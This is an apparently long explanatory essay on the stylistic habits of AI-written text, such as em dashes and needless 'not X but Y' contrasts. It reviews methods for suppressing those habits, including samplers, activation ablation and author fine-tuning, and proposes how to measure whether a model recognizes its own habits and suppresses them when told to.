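The researchers' own method keeps counting names as the stories accumulate. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names and estimates how probable each set is. A program checks how common each name was in the model's earlier stories and how common it is in the current collection. In the strict version, the program rejects any set containing a name that accounts for at least 2% of characters by either count, then picks the most probable remaining set. If "Nadia" becomes too common, the program starts rejecting it without anyone adding it to a list.

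The method reduced the average chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%, a 95% reduction. Having the model propose several sets of names, without the counts, achieved an 89% reduction. Names are unusually easy to control because a program can fill them in after the story is finished, whereas a contrast like "less about rushing and more about good bread" shapes the whole sentence.

Antislop's software can also repeat its comparison after a ban and add newly overused patterns to the list. However, with the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list, it adds none in later rounds. The suppression rates in the table cover only listed patterns, so a replacement habit wouldn't affect the rates.

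### Removing what post-training added

Habits of register are harder to list. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, looked for them by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Both continued the same human-written openings from essays, news, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces. Pangram's detector flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI writing, compared with 9.2% of the base models'.

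Models wrote all of these texts, so the gap can't reflect a difference between human and machine writing. The detector is in effect measuring a style that post-training makes more common. Some of the gap comes from the prompts, because the base models received plain text to continue and the post-trained models received a request in chat format. When three pairs of models received the same plain text, the gap was still 30.8 to 89.9 percentage points.

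The researchers then tried to remove this style with a method called PASTA (Post-training Alignment Signature Targeted Ablation).

1. The base and post-trained models write continuations for 25 examples, and a program records their internal states at every generated token.
2. For each layer, the program averages each model's states and subtracts the base model's average from the post-trained model's. It scales the result to a length of 1, which gives a direction, v.
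3. The researchers try removing each layer's direction and keep the one that gives the lowest Pangram flag rate on the 25 examples.
4. While the post-trained model writes new texts, the program removes that direction from its internal state at every layer.

If x is the internal state, the removal is

x′ = x − (x · v)v

The product x · v measures how far the state x extends in the direction v. For example, if x were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), the product would be 3. Subtracting 3v from x would remove the part along v and leave the rest unchanged, giving (0, 4).

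On 500 new prompts per model, the removal lowered Pangram's flag rate by 73.2 to 98.0 points in seven of eleven models. (The paper gives eight, but its table lists seven.) For Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 100% to 2%. It fell by 36.4 points for a Mistral model, 9.8 for the smallest Qwen model, and about 6 for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3.

Disturbing the model's state at random doesn't have this effect. In four models, the best of five random directions lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points. Because Pangram also helped choose the direction, other detectors are a fairer test. GPTZero's flag rate fell by 43.5 to 71.5 points in the same four models, though most of the less accurate detectors showed smaller drops.

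The failures suggest that a single direction doesn't always capture the style. In a version of Tulu 3 trained only on sample replies, removing the direction lowered Pangram's rate by 12 to 59 points, depending on the kind of text. After the next training stage, DPO, it lowered the rate by at most 12 points and had no effect on three of the five kinds of text. Later training may have spread the style across several directions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the method also failed on the early version of OLMo 3.

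A flag is also a yes-or-no label for a whole text, so a drop from 100% to 2% doesn't mean that 98% of the model's habits have gone. Anand and colleagues didn't count individual habits. In one of their examples, though, the ordinary post-trained model used the baker's construction, writing that success "isn't just hitting the cash flow positive mark. It's ensuring" a living wage. With the direction removed, the model made the same point without the contrast. But it generated the two passages separately, so the second might have lacked the contrast even if the direction had been left in.

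### Is the writing any better?

Removing the direction made the writing somewhat worse by the paper's measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the fluency and relevance of texts from five models on a scale of 1 to 5. The altered models scored 0.76 points lower than the ordinary post-trained models on fluency and 0.74 lower on relevance. They still scored higher than the base models, by 0.81 points on fluency and 2.22 on relevance. One of the researchers also rated 60 pairs of texts without knowing which system had written which text. In the 20 pairs that matched an altered model with an ordinary post-trained one, the altered models scored 0.50 points lower on fluency and no lower on relevance.

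The average loss may be understated because the five models included OLMo 3, whose style the removal hardly changed. The results also don't show whether people would prefer the new style, since the judge and the human rater were told to ignore style. In one story, an elaborate description of a storm became "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it", which some readers would consider an improvement. Few would say the same of "we can't be the same like them", which the altered model wrote in an essay. Removing more of the direction generally lowered the flag rate further but damaged the text more.

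*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives better evidence on readers' preferences. Models and graduates of creative writing programs wrote short passages in the style of well-known authors, and readers compared them without knowing which were AI-written. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, the AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of their texts, and readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred the human versions. The researchers then trained ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new texts. Readers with creative writing degrees now chose the AI version for quality about 58% of the time, and other readers about 70%.

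The training used no list of habits, so a model can lose much of its default style and keep its quality by imitating good prose. But the model also learned a particular author's voice, which may explain much of the improvement. Removing AI habits also doesn't matter equally to everyone, since the readers without creative writing degrees preferred the AI texts for quality even before the training.

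### What the methods cost and what they can reach

| Method | What finds the habit | Can it reach an unlisted habit? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antislop sampler | Word counts and handwritten search patterns | Words and short phrases, but not constructions | 69% less text per second with 1,000 patterns, 96% less with 8,000 |
| FTPO | The same | The same | A training run for each model |
| Boggia's choice among six drafts | A program that looks for one construction | No | Six drafts for every text |
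| Name counts from Mozo Quesada and colleagues | A running count | Yes, but only names | Extra requests to the model for each story |
| PASTA | The average difference between two models | Yes, but nobody can choose which | About 25 hours on a high-end chip for a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Training on an author, as in Chakrabarty and colleagues | Nothing has to find it | Yes | A median of $81 per author, plus the right to use the books |

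The sampler's figures are close to a worst case, since few people would ban thousands of patterns. The time for PASTA includes generating the test texts. PASTA also needs the weights of both the post-trained model and its base model, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release. The baker could still ask for six notices and keep the one with the fewest contrasts, but she would have to know what to look for.

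PASTA and training on an author's writing can remove habits that nobody has named, but they may also remove useful features. Boggia's adapter for "not X but Y" was more selective, and so is a word ban like the one Candussio and colleagues enforced in Taboo, but both require someone to identify the target beforehand.

### Recognition is not necessary

The sampler shows most clearly that a model doesn't need to recognize a pattern for it to be suppressed. A program finds the pattern and lowers its probability, which would work even if the model couldn't identify the pattern. FTPO and PASTA support the same conclusion a little less directly, because altering a model might also alter what it recognizes. Neither study included questions to the models about their habits before or after the change.

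These results don't settle whether the recognition explanation or the control explanation is right. Like the underlining test, the sampler locates the habit for the model, which would help if recognition were the problem. But it also makes the habitual wording less probable, which would help a model that recognizes its habit but can't control it. A program that pointed out the phrase without changing any probabilities would distinguish between the two explanations.

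The results count against an extreme version of the control account, in which the model has no alternative to its habitual wording. The sampler mostly chose replacements that were already plausible under the model's own probabilities. For these words and phrases, at least, the model had alternatives but usually gave the habitual wording a higher probability.

Better recognition could still help a model follow an instruction. Autocorrect can fix spelling mistakes that a phone's owner would never have spotted, but she would still benefit from spotting them in a handwritten letter. When the baker types "Stop doing that", the chatbot has to follow the instruction by itself, without an outside program to search its draft or change its probabilities. To do that, it might need to notice that "less about rushing and more about good bread" is another case of the banned contrast.

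## How can suppression of an unnoticed habit be measured?

Two notices are too few to show whether the baker's chatbot missed "less about rushing and more about good bread" or recognized it and wrote it anyway. A researcher would need many notices, and would have to measure separately how much less often a habit appears after the model is told to avoid it and how well the model can find that habit in a text. No study seems to have measured both for the same habits of style. A small study would need a few hundred texts from one model, a comparable set of human texts, a program that counts phrases and someone to check its counts.

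### The share of the excess removed

Suppression involves three rates, all from the same genre:

- r₀, the model's default rate, when the prompt doesn't mention style
- r₁, its rate on the same tasks with the instruction added
- h, the human rate

The share of the excess that the instruction removes is

E = (r₀ − r₁) / (r₀ − h)

E is 0 if the model's use of the feature doesn't change and 1 if it falls exactly to the human rate. If E is above 1, the model uses the feature less than people do.

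Boggia's counts of "not X but Y" and similar constructions in English speeches give r₀ = 33.5 and h = 14.9 per 10,000 words, an excess of 18.6. He tested an instruction only in Italian, but if a similar instruction halved the English rate, it would remove 16.75 of that excess, and E would be about 0.90. Halving the rate would remove nearly all of the excess because people use these constructions too.

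Boggia's own measure, the Epanorthosis Index, takes its name from the classical term for correcting what one has just said. It compares a rate with the human rate in the same genre:

EI = r / h

In the example, the index falls from about 2.2 to 1.1. The index describes a single collection of texts, while E describes a change. Boggia also proposes averaging the absolute value of the index's logarithm over all genres. With natural logarithms, the average for his seven English genres is about 0.66, so the models' rates typically differ from the human rate by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction.

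E is only worth calculating for habits that are clearly more frequent in the models' writing than in people's. In informal question-and-answer writing, the models' rate was 1.3 per 10,000 words and the human rate was 8.2, an index of 0.16. An instruction that halved the models' rate would move it further from the human rate, and E would be −0.09. E is also unstable when the models' rate is already close to the human rate. In encyclopedia articles, the models' rate was 1.4 and the human rate was 1.2, so a fall to 1.0 would give an E of 2 for a change of 0.4 per 10,000 words.

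E doesn't measure obedience either. *The Last Fingerprint* reports the em dash rates needed to compare E with obedience, using its average for published essays, 3.23 per 1,000 words, as h.

| Explicit ban on em dashes | Fall in the rate | E |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −0.30 |

When told to use no dashes, GPT-4.1 still used some, but it lost almost all of its excess over human writing. GPT-5.4 used none, but it had used few to begin with, so removing them took its writing further from human writing. When an instruction forbids something outright, the fall in how often it appears is a fairer score than E. E suits requests like "write less like an AI", which ask for ordinary writing.

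### Which human texts?

E depends on which human text is used to calculate h. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compares models with four collections of human text from before ChatGPT. The collection it uses for essays consists of blog posts, which contain 0.026 em dashes per 1,000 words. Using that figure for h instead of 3.23 lowers GPT-4.1's E from 0.92 to 0.67, although the model's writing is the same.

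Some of this gap comes from how people type. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most keyboards have no em dash key, so a blogger may type a hyphen where an editor would print a dash. The baker should use notices that shopkeepers wrote before ChatGPT as her standard, and count a spaced hyphen as a dash if the shopkeepers typed dashes that way.

A closer match is possible when the model continues a human text. Milička and colleagues compared each continuation with what the author really wrote next, using the six dimensions of register described earlier. For each dimension, their score is

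b = average difference between the human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts

The denominator accounts for drift in human writing. The second halves of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the first halves, so they were less conversational. If the comparison had used only the opening, a change that human authors also make would have been attributed to the models.

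### When the counter makes mistakes

A program can count em dashes perfectly, but it can only guess which sentences contain a needless contrast. Its precision is the share of the sentences it flags that really contain the habit. Its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The two together correct a count:

true rate = counted rate × precision / recall

Boggia checked his Italian program against 206 passages of about 150 words that two people had marked by hand. Its precision was 0.82 on text by models and 0.17 on text by people. Models tend to use "not X but Y" for the emphatic correction the program is meant to detect, whereas people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts.

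Errors this uneven can badly distort a comparison. If, as an illustration, the English program had those same precisions on model and human text, and equal recall on both, the models' rate would fall from 33.5 to 27.5 and the human rate from 14.9 to 2.5. The ratio between them would rise from 2.2 to about 11. An instruction that halved the models' rate would then have an E of 0.55 instead of 0.90, because much more of the original rate would count as excess.

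These corrected figures aren't estimates of the real rates, because nobody has validated the English program, and the Italian passages came from other genres and included only 26 by models. The program's recall is also unlikely to be equal on human and model text. In transcribed Italian speech, it found one of seven real corrections, and most of those it missed used expressions like "I mean" instead of "not". If recall were twice as high on model text, the ratio of 11 would fall to about 5.4.

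The instruction can also change the program's precision. An 18% error rate would make about six of the 33.5 constructions counted in the models' speeches false. If the count fell to 16.75 and those six remained, the real cases would have fallen by 61%, and E would be 0.67. A researcher should therefore hand-check a sample from all three collections (default, instructed and human), including sentences the program did not flag. The checkers shouldn't know which collection each sentence came from.

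Even careful readers will disagree. Before they settled their differences, Boggia's two annotators had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, therefore recommend reporting both the share of replies that contain a pattern and the share in which at least one use is unnecessary. A program can calculate the first, but the second needs human judgment, guided by examples of appropriate use.

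### Measuring recognition

To measure recognition, the researcher would give the model finished texts and ask it to quote every instance of the habit. The texts should include some that the model wrote without any instruction about style, some by other models, and some by people. Each text should appear in a new conversation without a label identifying its author, because a model may judge a text differently if it knows who wrote it.

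A hit is a real instance of the habit that the model quotes. A false alarm is a harmless sentence that it quotes, such as "The shop is on Mill Lane, not Mill Road." Counting hits alone would reward a model that quotes everything. Suppose the texts contain 20 needless contrasts and 20 useful ones, and the model quotes 18 of the needless ones and 12 of the useful ones. Its hit rate is 90%, but it left only 40% of the useful contrasts alone, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 65%.

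If the model finds 90% of the contrasts in other models' texts and 60% in its own, it may have particular trouble spotting them in its own writing, or its contrasts may just be subtler. A second model should therefore mark the first model's drafts too, as in the outsider comparisons used to test self-knowledge. If the second model also finds 60%, the difficulty lies in the drafts.

The closest existing test is in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 19 experts what makes a text "slop", slang for generic, low-quality AI text, and turned their answers into a guide covering qualities such as relevance, repetition and tone. Three professional editors then used the guide to mark news articles and short answers to search queries. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide.

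People labeled about a third of the texts slop, while the models labeled only 3% to 8% of them that way. When GPT-5 had to extract the offending passages, it found less than a fifth of the characters people had marked, and giving it up to five marked examples hardly helped. A much smaller Qwen model trained for the task found 30%.

The three editors agreed on the overall label barely more than chance would predict, if at all, though they overlapped considerably on which passages were bad. This doesn't show that models can't recognize their habits, because relevance and tone are much vaguer than "not X but Y", the texts were not GPT-5's own, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier. A test of single, well-defined constructions could turn out very differently.

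### Changing what the model can recognize

To test whether recognizing a habit helps a model suppress it, a researcher has to change how well the model can recognize the habit while keeping the request the same. Measuring recognition and suppression side by side wouldn't prove a causal link, because a developer may have trained the model both to know about em dashes and to avoid them.

The baker's request could be, "Write a notice that we now open on Sundays. Leave out the habits of style that make your writing sound like an AI's." The researcher would then add one of four levels of help.

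| Level | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| No name | Nothing |
| Name only | "One of them is the needless contrast." |
| Definition | The name, plus "This means denying or playing down something no reader would have assumed." |
| Marked examples | The definition, plus three sentences from the model's earlier drafts with the contrast underlined |

The model should also do the marking test at each level of help, in separate conversations, to show whether the help improved recognition. Suppose balanced accuracy rises from 60% when the habit isn't named to 95% with marked examples. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.9 over the same levels, that strongly supports the recognition account. If E stays near 0.2, the model can identify the habit but still doesn't avoid it, as the control account predicts. If a model already scores 95% when the habit isn't named, the recognition account can explain little of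 any failure to suppress it.

The help improves recognition, but it also makes the request clearer, which is step one on the earlier list, and puts more emphasis on one habit. As a control, some prompts should instead include a definition and marked examples of a different habit, at about the same length. If needless contrasts fall just as much under those prompts, the model is responding to the extra emphasis on style.

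Naming or quoting a habit can also encourage it. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an agent that questions physics students without tutoring them. When its developers gave it a list of praise phrases that it must never use, it praised students more. They then replaced the list with a few permitted openers and the principle that replies to correct and wrong answers must look the same. After that, none of 16 replies in a test designed to elicit praise contained any. The test was tiny and the fix changed two things at once, but quoted examples could also encourage the habit at the "marked examples" level. This could hide an improvement in recognition, so the researcher also needs a prompt that quotes the three sentences without asking the model to avoid anything. Examples meant as models to follow can also encourage a habit, as Lita's stock openings showed.

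Finally, the researcher has to show that the model can write the plain version. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made a similar check in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which studied what models do when a system prompt and a user give opposing instructions, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain prose". They first tested each instruction alone, and all eight models followed them at least 94% of the time. The difficulty of the instructions therefore couldn't explain why one model followed the system prompt in only 10% of the conflicts. The underlining test is the equivalent check for a habit. If the model can restate a marked contrast plainly but keeps the habit in whole notices, it can produce the plain wording but can't reliably keep to it over a longer text.

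### Recognized and suppressed

The results for each habit fit into a four-cell table, based on whether the model recognizes the habit and whether it suppresses it. Recognition has to be tested on drafts written without the instruction to suppress the default style, because a habit the model has suppressed no longer appears in the text.

| | Suppressed after the request | Not suppressed |
|---|---|---|
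| **Recognized in the marking test** | Both accounts allow this | The control account predicts that failures fall here |
| **Not recognized** | The model avoided the habit without being able to point it out, so recognition wasn't necessary | The recognition account predicts that failures fall here |

Suppose a researcher tests 60 habits with the "no name" prompt. The model recognizes 40 of them and suppresses 30 of those. It also suppresses 5 of the 20 it doesn't recognize. It therefore suppresses 75% of the habits it recognizes but only 25% of the rest, and it didn't recognize 15 of the 25 habits it failed to suppress.

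That would favor the recognition account but not settle the matter. The model might also be unable to control those 15 habits, since a failure of recognition can hide a failure of control. The researcher can check by repeating the test on the 15 with marked examples. If 12 of them now fall to the human rate, the main obstacle was probably recognition. If only 2 do, the model also had trouble with control. Whatever the result, the 10 habits that the model recognized but kept are evidence for the control account, provided the model understood that the request covered them.

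The cutoffs for calling a habit recognized or suppressed are arbitrary. A researcher might set them at a balanced accuracy of 80% for recognition and an E of 0.8 for suppression, but should choose these numbers before seeing the results and also publish the scores themselves.

### Habits that the instruction leaves out

The baker's second notice replaced one contrast with another that she hadn't named. To catch such substitutions, a researcher needs a list of habits that the model overuses, including some that nobody would think of. The program by Paech and colleagues can list overused words and short phrases, and Graphite's counts are another source, but a human reader still has to identify overused constructions.

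The researcher would sort the list into families, such as contrasts, intensifiers and closing phrases, then randomly choose half of each family to name in the prompt and hold out the other half. A second round would swap the halves, so that each habit is named in only one round. Without this swap, the named habits might drop more in frequency than the held-out ones just because they were better known.

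The unnamed habits can fall, stay the same or rise. A fall within the same family suggests that the model generalized from the names it received, although an equal fall in every family may only mean that it moved to a plainer register. A rise is substitution. Its size can be expressed as

substitution share = rise in unnamed habits / fall in named habits

If named contrasts fall from 10 to 2 per 1,000 words and unnamed ones rise from 1 to 5, the share is 4/8, or 0.5, which means the rise in unnamed contrasts offsets half of the drop in named ones.

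*The Last Fingerprint* allows a rough comparison of this kind, because one of its prompts banned Markdown without mentioning em dashes. For GPT-4.1, E was 0.92 when the prompt named the dash and 0.40 when it didn't. For Claude Opus 4.6, the values were 1.62 and 1.58, so naming the dash made almost no difference. Ikeda and Ishikawa separated named from unnamed vocabulary more deliberately, but E can't be calculated for Lita because there is no rate from before the ban.

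Near-copies of a suppressed habit should be counted separately. In the game of Taboo, Candussio and colleagues counted forbidden words separately from words with the same root. When the ban was in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b with written reasoning never used a forbidden word, and its few violations were all related forms. Similarly, a model might drop "it's not X, it's Y" but write "it isn't so much X as Y" instead. The second phrasing is a variant of the first, so it shouldn't be counted as full suppression or as an unrelated habit.

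r₀ has to be measured on a different sample from the one used to find the habits. A phrase gets onto the list partly because it happened to be frequent in the first sample, so it will tend to be rarer in the next one even if the model isn't told to suppress it. A researcher who reused the first sample would mistake this drop for suppression. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend separate samples for discovering patterns and testing them.

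### Length, judges and chance

Longer texts have more chances to show a habit, so rates per word or character are safer than the share of texts with the habit. A few extreme texts can still distort an average. In *SlopBench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro three times wrote more than 2,000 words for a task that asked for 25 to 70. Those three replies, out of 1,120, raised its excess-length score to 19.2. The score would have been 8.3 if the benchmark had capped the excess counted per reply.

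An instruction can also suppress a habit by making the text worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested simple bans, including bans on commas, colons and semicolons, and reports that models obeyed most of them more than 90% of the time, but that replies became less helpful even when the models obeyed. For example, a notice that reads only "Open Sundays" avoids needless contrasts but leaves out the opening hours. The researcher should check that each text still contains the required facts and compare its length with the default version's.

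A language model may share the habit and miss it, so it shouldn't judge whether the habit is present unless someone has checked its scores against human ones. AI detectors can fail differently, by giving every text the same score. Roongta and colleagues gave the detector Pangram 18 texts by six models, and it labeled all of them 100% AI-generated, so its score couldn't show which texts had more of any habit. Their public vote on which texts were sloppier also did little to separate the models, whose ratings varied about as much as they would have if all the models had been equally sloppy.

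If a study tests 60 habits at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about three would appear to change by chance. A strict remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. A result in any of Boggia's seven genres would then need a p-value below 0.007, and Milička and colleagues, who made 198 comparisons, effectively required 0.00025. A researcher can avoid some of this problem by naming one main outcome in advance, such as the difference in E between "no name" and "marked examples", averaged over all habits.

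The texts aren't fully independent either. Twenty notices about Sunday opening will share phrases because they share a topic. Roongta and colleagues attributed part of the variation in how often a model reused its opening words to the model or the task, and the task accounted for 39% of that part. Adding tasks is therefore more useful than adding texts on the same task, and the margins of error should come from resampling whole tasks.

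Default and instructed texts should also be generated in the same period. Wu and colleagues describe how Xiaomi replaced one of its models in September 2026 with a version that repeated itself less, without changing the model's name. Anyone who measured r₀ before the replacement and r₁ after it could have wrongly attributed the drop in repetition to the instruction.

### What existing benchmarks cover

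*SlopBench* covers the first part of this design best. Eighteen models wrote emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages for 112 tasks, up to ten times each. The benchmark scores length, repeated openings, paragraph rhythm and a list of fixed expressions. The typical model used most of the classic expressions, including "delve" and "tapestry", no more often than humans did. The em dash was the only one that was far more common than in human writing in all four genres.

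However, its scoring hides some of the information needed for E. An expression scores 0 at or below the human rate and 100 at three times that rate. A model that uses the expression a fifth as often as people do therefore gets the same perfect score as one that matches them, and a model at ten times the human rate scores the same as one at three times. Some of the tasks forbid a list or a formal greeting, but no model did the same task without that rule, so the effect of the instruction is unknown.

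Benchmarks of instruction following measure how often models meet a requirement when told to, but not how often they meet it by default. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores models on 21 requirements. Models were nearly perfect at "use positive language" and "avoid contradictions", but had more trouble keeping a text within a set range of reading difficulty, where scores ranged from 0.80 down to 0.42. The near-perfect scores are hard to interpret without default rates, because a chatbot probably uses positive language anyway.

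EQ-Bench's Slop Score, which Wu and colleagues describe, uses published weights to combine counts of overused words, contrast constructions and three-word phrases in stories and essays. It can be used as it is to measure r₀ and r₁. However, the combined score could stay the same while one habit replaced another, so a test of substitution would need the separate counts.

| Source | Default and human rates | Effect of an instruction | Recognition | Unnamed habits |
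|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roongta and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Milička and colleagues | Yes, for register | No | No | No |
| Paech and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Finds them, but doesn't test an instruction |
| *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* | No | Compliance only | No | No |
| Boggia | Yes | Yes, in Italian | No | No |
| *The Last Fingerprint* | Yes | Yes | No | Em dashes under a Markdown ban |
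| Shaib and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but not for the model's own drafts | No |

Most of the parts already exist, though for different models and habits. The missing part is a test that asks a model to mark habits in its own drafts, covering the same habits whose rates the researcher measures before and after the instruction. The baker could try a small version by giving the chatbot 20 of its default notices, asking it to quote every needless contrast in each one, and checking its answers by hand.
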